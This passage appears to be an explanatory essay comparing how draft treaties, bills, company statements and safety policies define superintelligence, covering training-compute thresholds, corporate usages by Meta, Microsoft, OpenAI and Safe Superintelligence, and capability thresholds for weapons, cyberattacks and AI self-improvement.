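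A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive abilities so far above human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That could describe one mind or many. Inspectors wouldn't have to apply the definition, because the treaty would prohibit any training run above a fixed amount of computing, whatever the developer hoped to build, and would put clusters of more than 16 powerful AI chips under international monitoring.

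### Counting operations

Before training a model, a developer can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training will take. This makes the number attractive to lawmakers, who can't measure the intelligence of a model that doesn't exist yet. The table shows several thresholds and how long 10,000 chips would take to reach each one. The times are for chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

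| Text | Operations in training | Effect of passing the threshold | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | Training is prohibited | 3 days |
| Sanders and Casar bill, according to Landes | 10<sup>25</sup> | Development pauses until safety rules exist | 29 days |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | 29 days |
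| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | 10<sup>26</sup> | The system counts as "advanced" and needs testing | 290 days |

None of these numbers marks the start of superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That exceeds the first three thresholds, although GPT-4 was well below human experts in most fields. The 10<sup>30</sup> operations that Karnofsky supposed for a human-level system are ten thousand times the highest threshold in the table.

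MIRI's thresholds are deliberately low because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. A low limit is safer if that amount turns out to be small, but it also stops many harmless projects. Setting the limit too low does much less harm in a law that only requires testing than in a ban.

The right computing threshold also changes as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about a third as much computing as the year before to get the same result. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take less than 10<sup>25</sup> in just over two years. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill allows for this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods, which is much harder to police than a data center because researchers can develop ideas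 anywhere.

SB3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines a model as a "frontier model" if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or if the computing cost more than $100 million. At $2 an hour for each H100, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $140 million, so a developer would reach the cost threshold first. If the price of computing halved, the developer would reach the operations threshold first.

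The most serious gap in these thresholds concerns superintelligence as many cooperating minds, because they all count the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it. Suppose a developer trains an expert-level model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, the law would not cover the model, whether the developer ran one copy or a million. MIRI's monitoring of chips could detect the million copies, since running them would take a great many chips.

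### What companies say they are building

Meta and Microsoft both use the word "superintelligence" for products, but they attach very different conditions to it. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", an AI that would help each user achieve their own goals. He told investors that superintelligence means AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way".

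This is a strict form of the single-mind reading, because one exception disqualifies a system. If Meta's AI were better than every human at everything except reading clocks, it wouldn't qualify. But "personal" describes whom the AI serves, not how capable it is. Meta could sell an assistant under this name long before it met the definition, and customers would have no agreed test to support an objection.

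Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in November 2025 that he wanted a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people and stays within limits, as opposed to an unlimited and highly autonomous system. This description is mostly about how a system should behave, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still not be the kind of superintelligence that Microsoft wants.

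Microsoft also speaks of "medical superintelligence", which doesn't have to be general. In June 2025 it reported that a diagnostic system had solved about 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. Microsoft's usage is easier to test than any other company's. But the doctors worked without the colleagues, textbooks and AI tools they would normally have, so the result exaggerates the lead the system would have over a hospital. Bostrom's definition excludes a system that excels only at medicine, however large its lead.

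In the 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders described superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the threshold for superintelligence is higher than that by an unstated amount. More concretely, the post suggests that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

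That comparison suits the many-minds reading, since output can come from many workers as easily as from one great mind. The million expert instances, running nonstop, would work 8.76 billion hours a year. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, who would work about 4.2 billion hours a year at 2,000 hours each. Economists could estimate whether the instances produced as much value as a large corporation, and might conclude that they did even if no instance ever had an idea beyond an ordinary expert's.

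The company Safe Superintelligence didn't define superintelligence in its 2024 founding announcement. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had also co-written OpenAI's post, described it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a mind that could learn to do every job, rather than one that already knew how. He compared it to a very able and eager 15-year-old.

This definition is close to Chollet's view that intelligence lies in acquiring skills efficiently. It treats superintelligence as a single mind, but that mind might be released before it had outperformed anyone. A tester could give the system unfamiliar jobs and measure how quickly it learned them. The test would miss a system that could already do every job but was slow to learn new ones, although that system could transform the economy just as much.

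### Thresholds for named capabilities

On the day Trump signed the executive order, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the accord's title, its safeguards don't depend on whether a system is superintelligent. According to Arnold & Porter, the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have internal teams, outside auditors and board committees check the work.

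AI companies had already taken this approach in their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each had two thresholds, "High" for a model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for one that could open up new routes. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

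For cyberattacks, one way to reach the Critical level was to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level was that moving from one generation of models to the next took a fifth of the time it had in 2024, and that this pace lasted for several months. OpenAI fixed the comparison year so that the threshold wouldn't rise as research sped up, much as Genewein and colleagues fixed their experts' technology at 2010.

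Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 had similar thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Companies can test for such abilities, though not precisely. In a trial before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, small groups of people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. A better plan doesn't prove that someone could make the weapon. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards as a precaution. A company can act on doubt because the policy takes only some effort and money, but a law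 that sends people to prison needs more certainty.

These thresholds mostly avoid the dispute between the single-mind and many-minds readings. Research going five times as fast would meet the threshold whether one brilliant model or a million ordinary copies did the work. The thresholds can also apply to uneven systems. A model that is very good at finding software flaws but very bad at understanding a room would fail most definitions of superintelligence, yet it could still reach the cyberattack threshold.

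The main weakness of these lists is that somebody has to think of each danger in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked abilities and chose to handle it through usage rules instead. That may be reasonable, but a model's persuasive ability would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. The following year, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI changed people's minds more than elite debaters did. A definition based on general superiority to humans would include persuasion without anyone having to list it.

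Companies also choose their own thresholds, run many of the tests themselves and can change the rules later. Some lawmakers want to make parts of this process compulsory. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next AI with little help from people. Companies would have to disclose such work and have it audited. An auditor could examine how much of the work people still do, which would be difficult but easier than deciding whether the resulting AI exceeds human intelligence across most domains.
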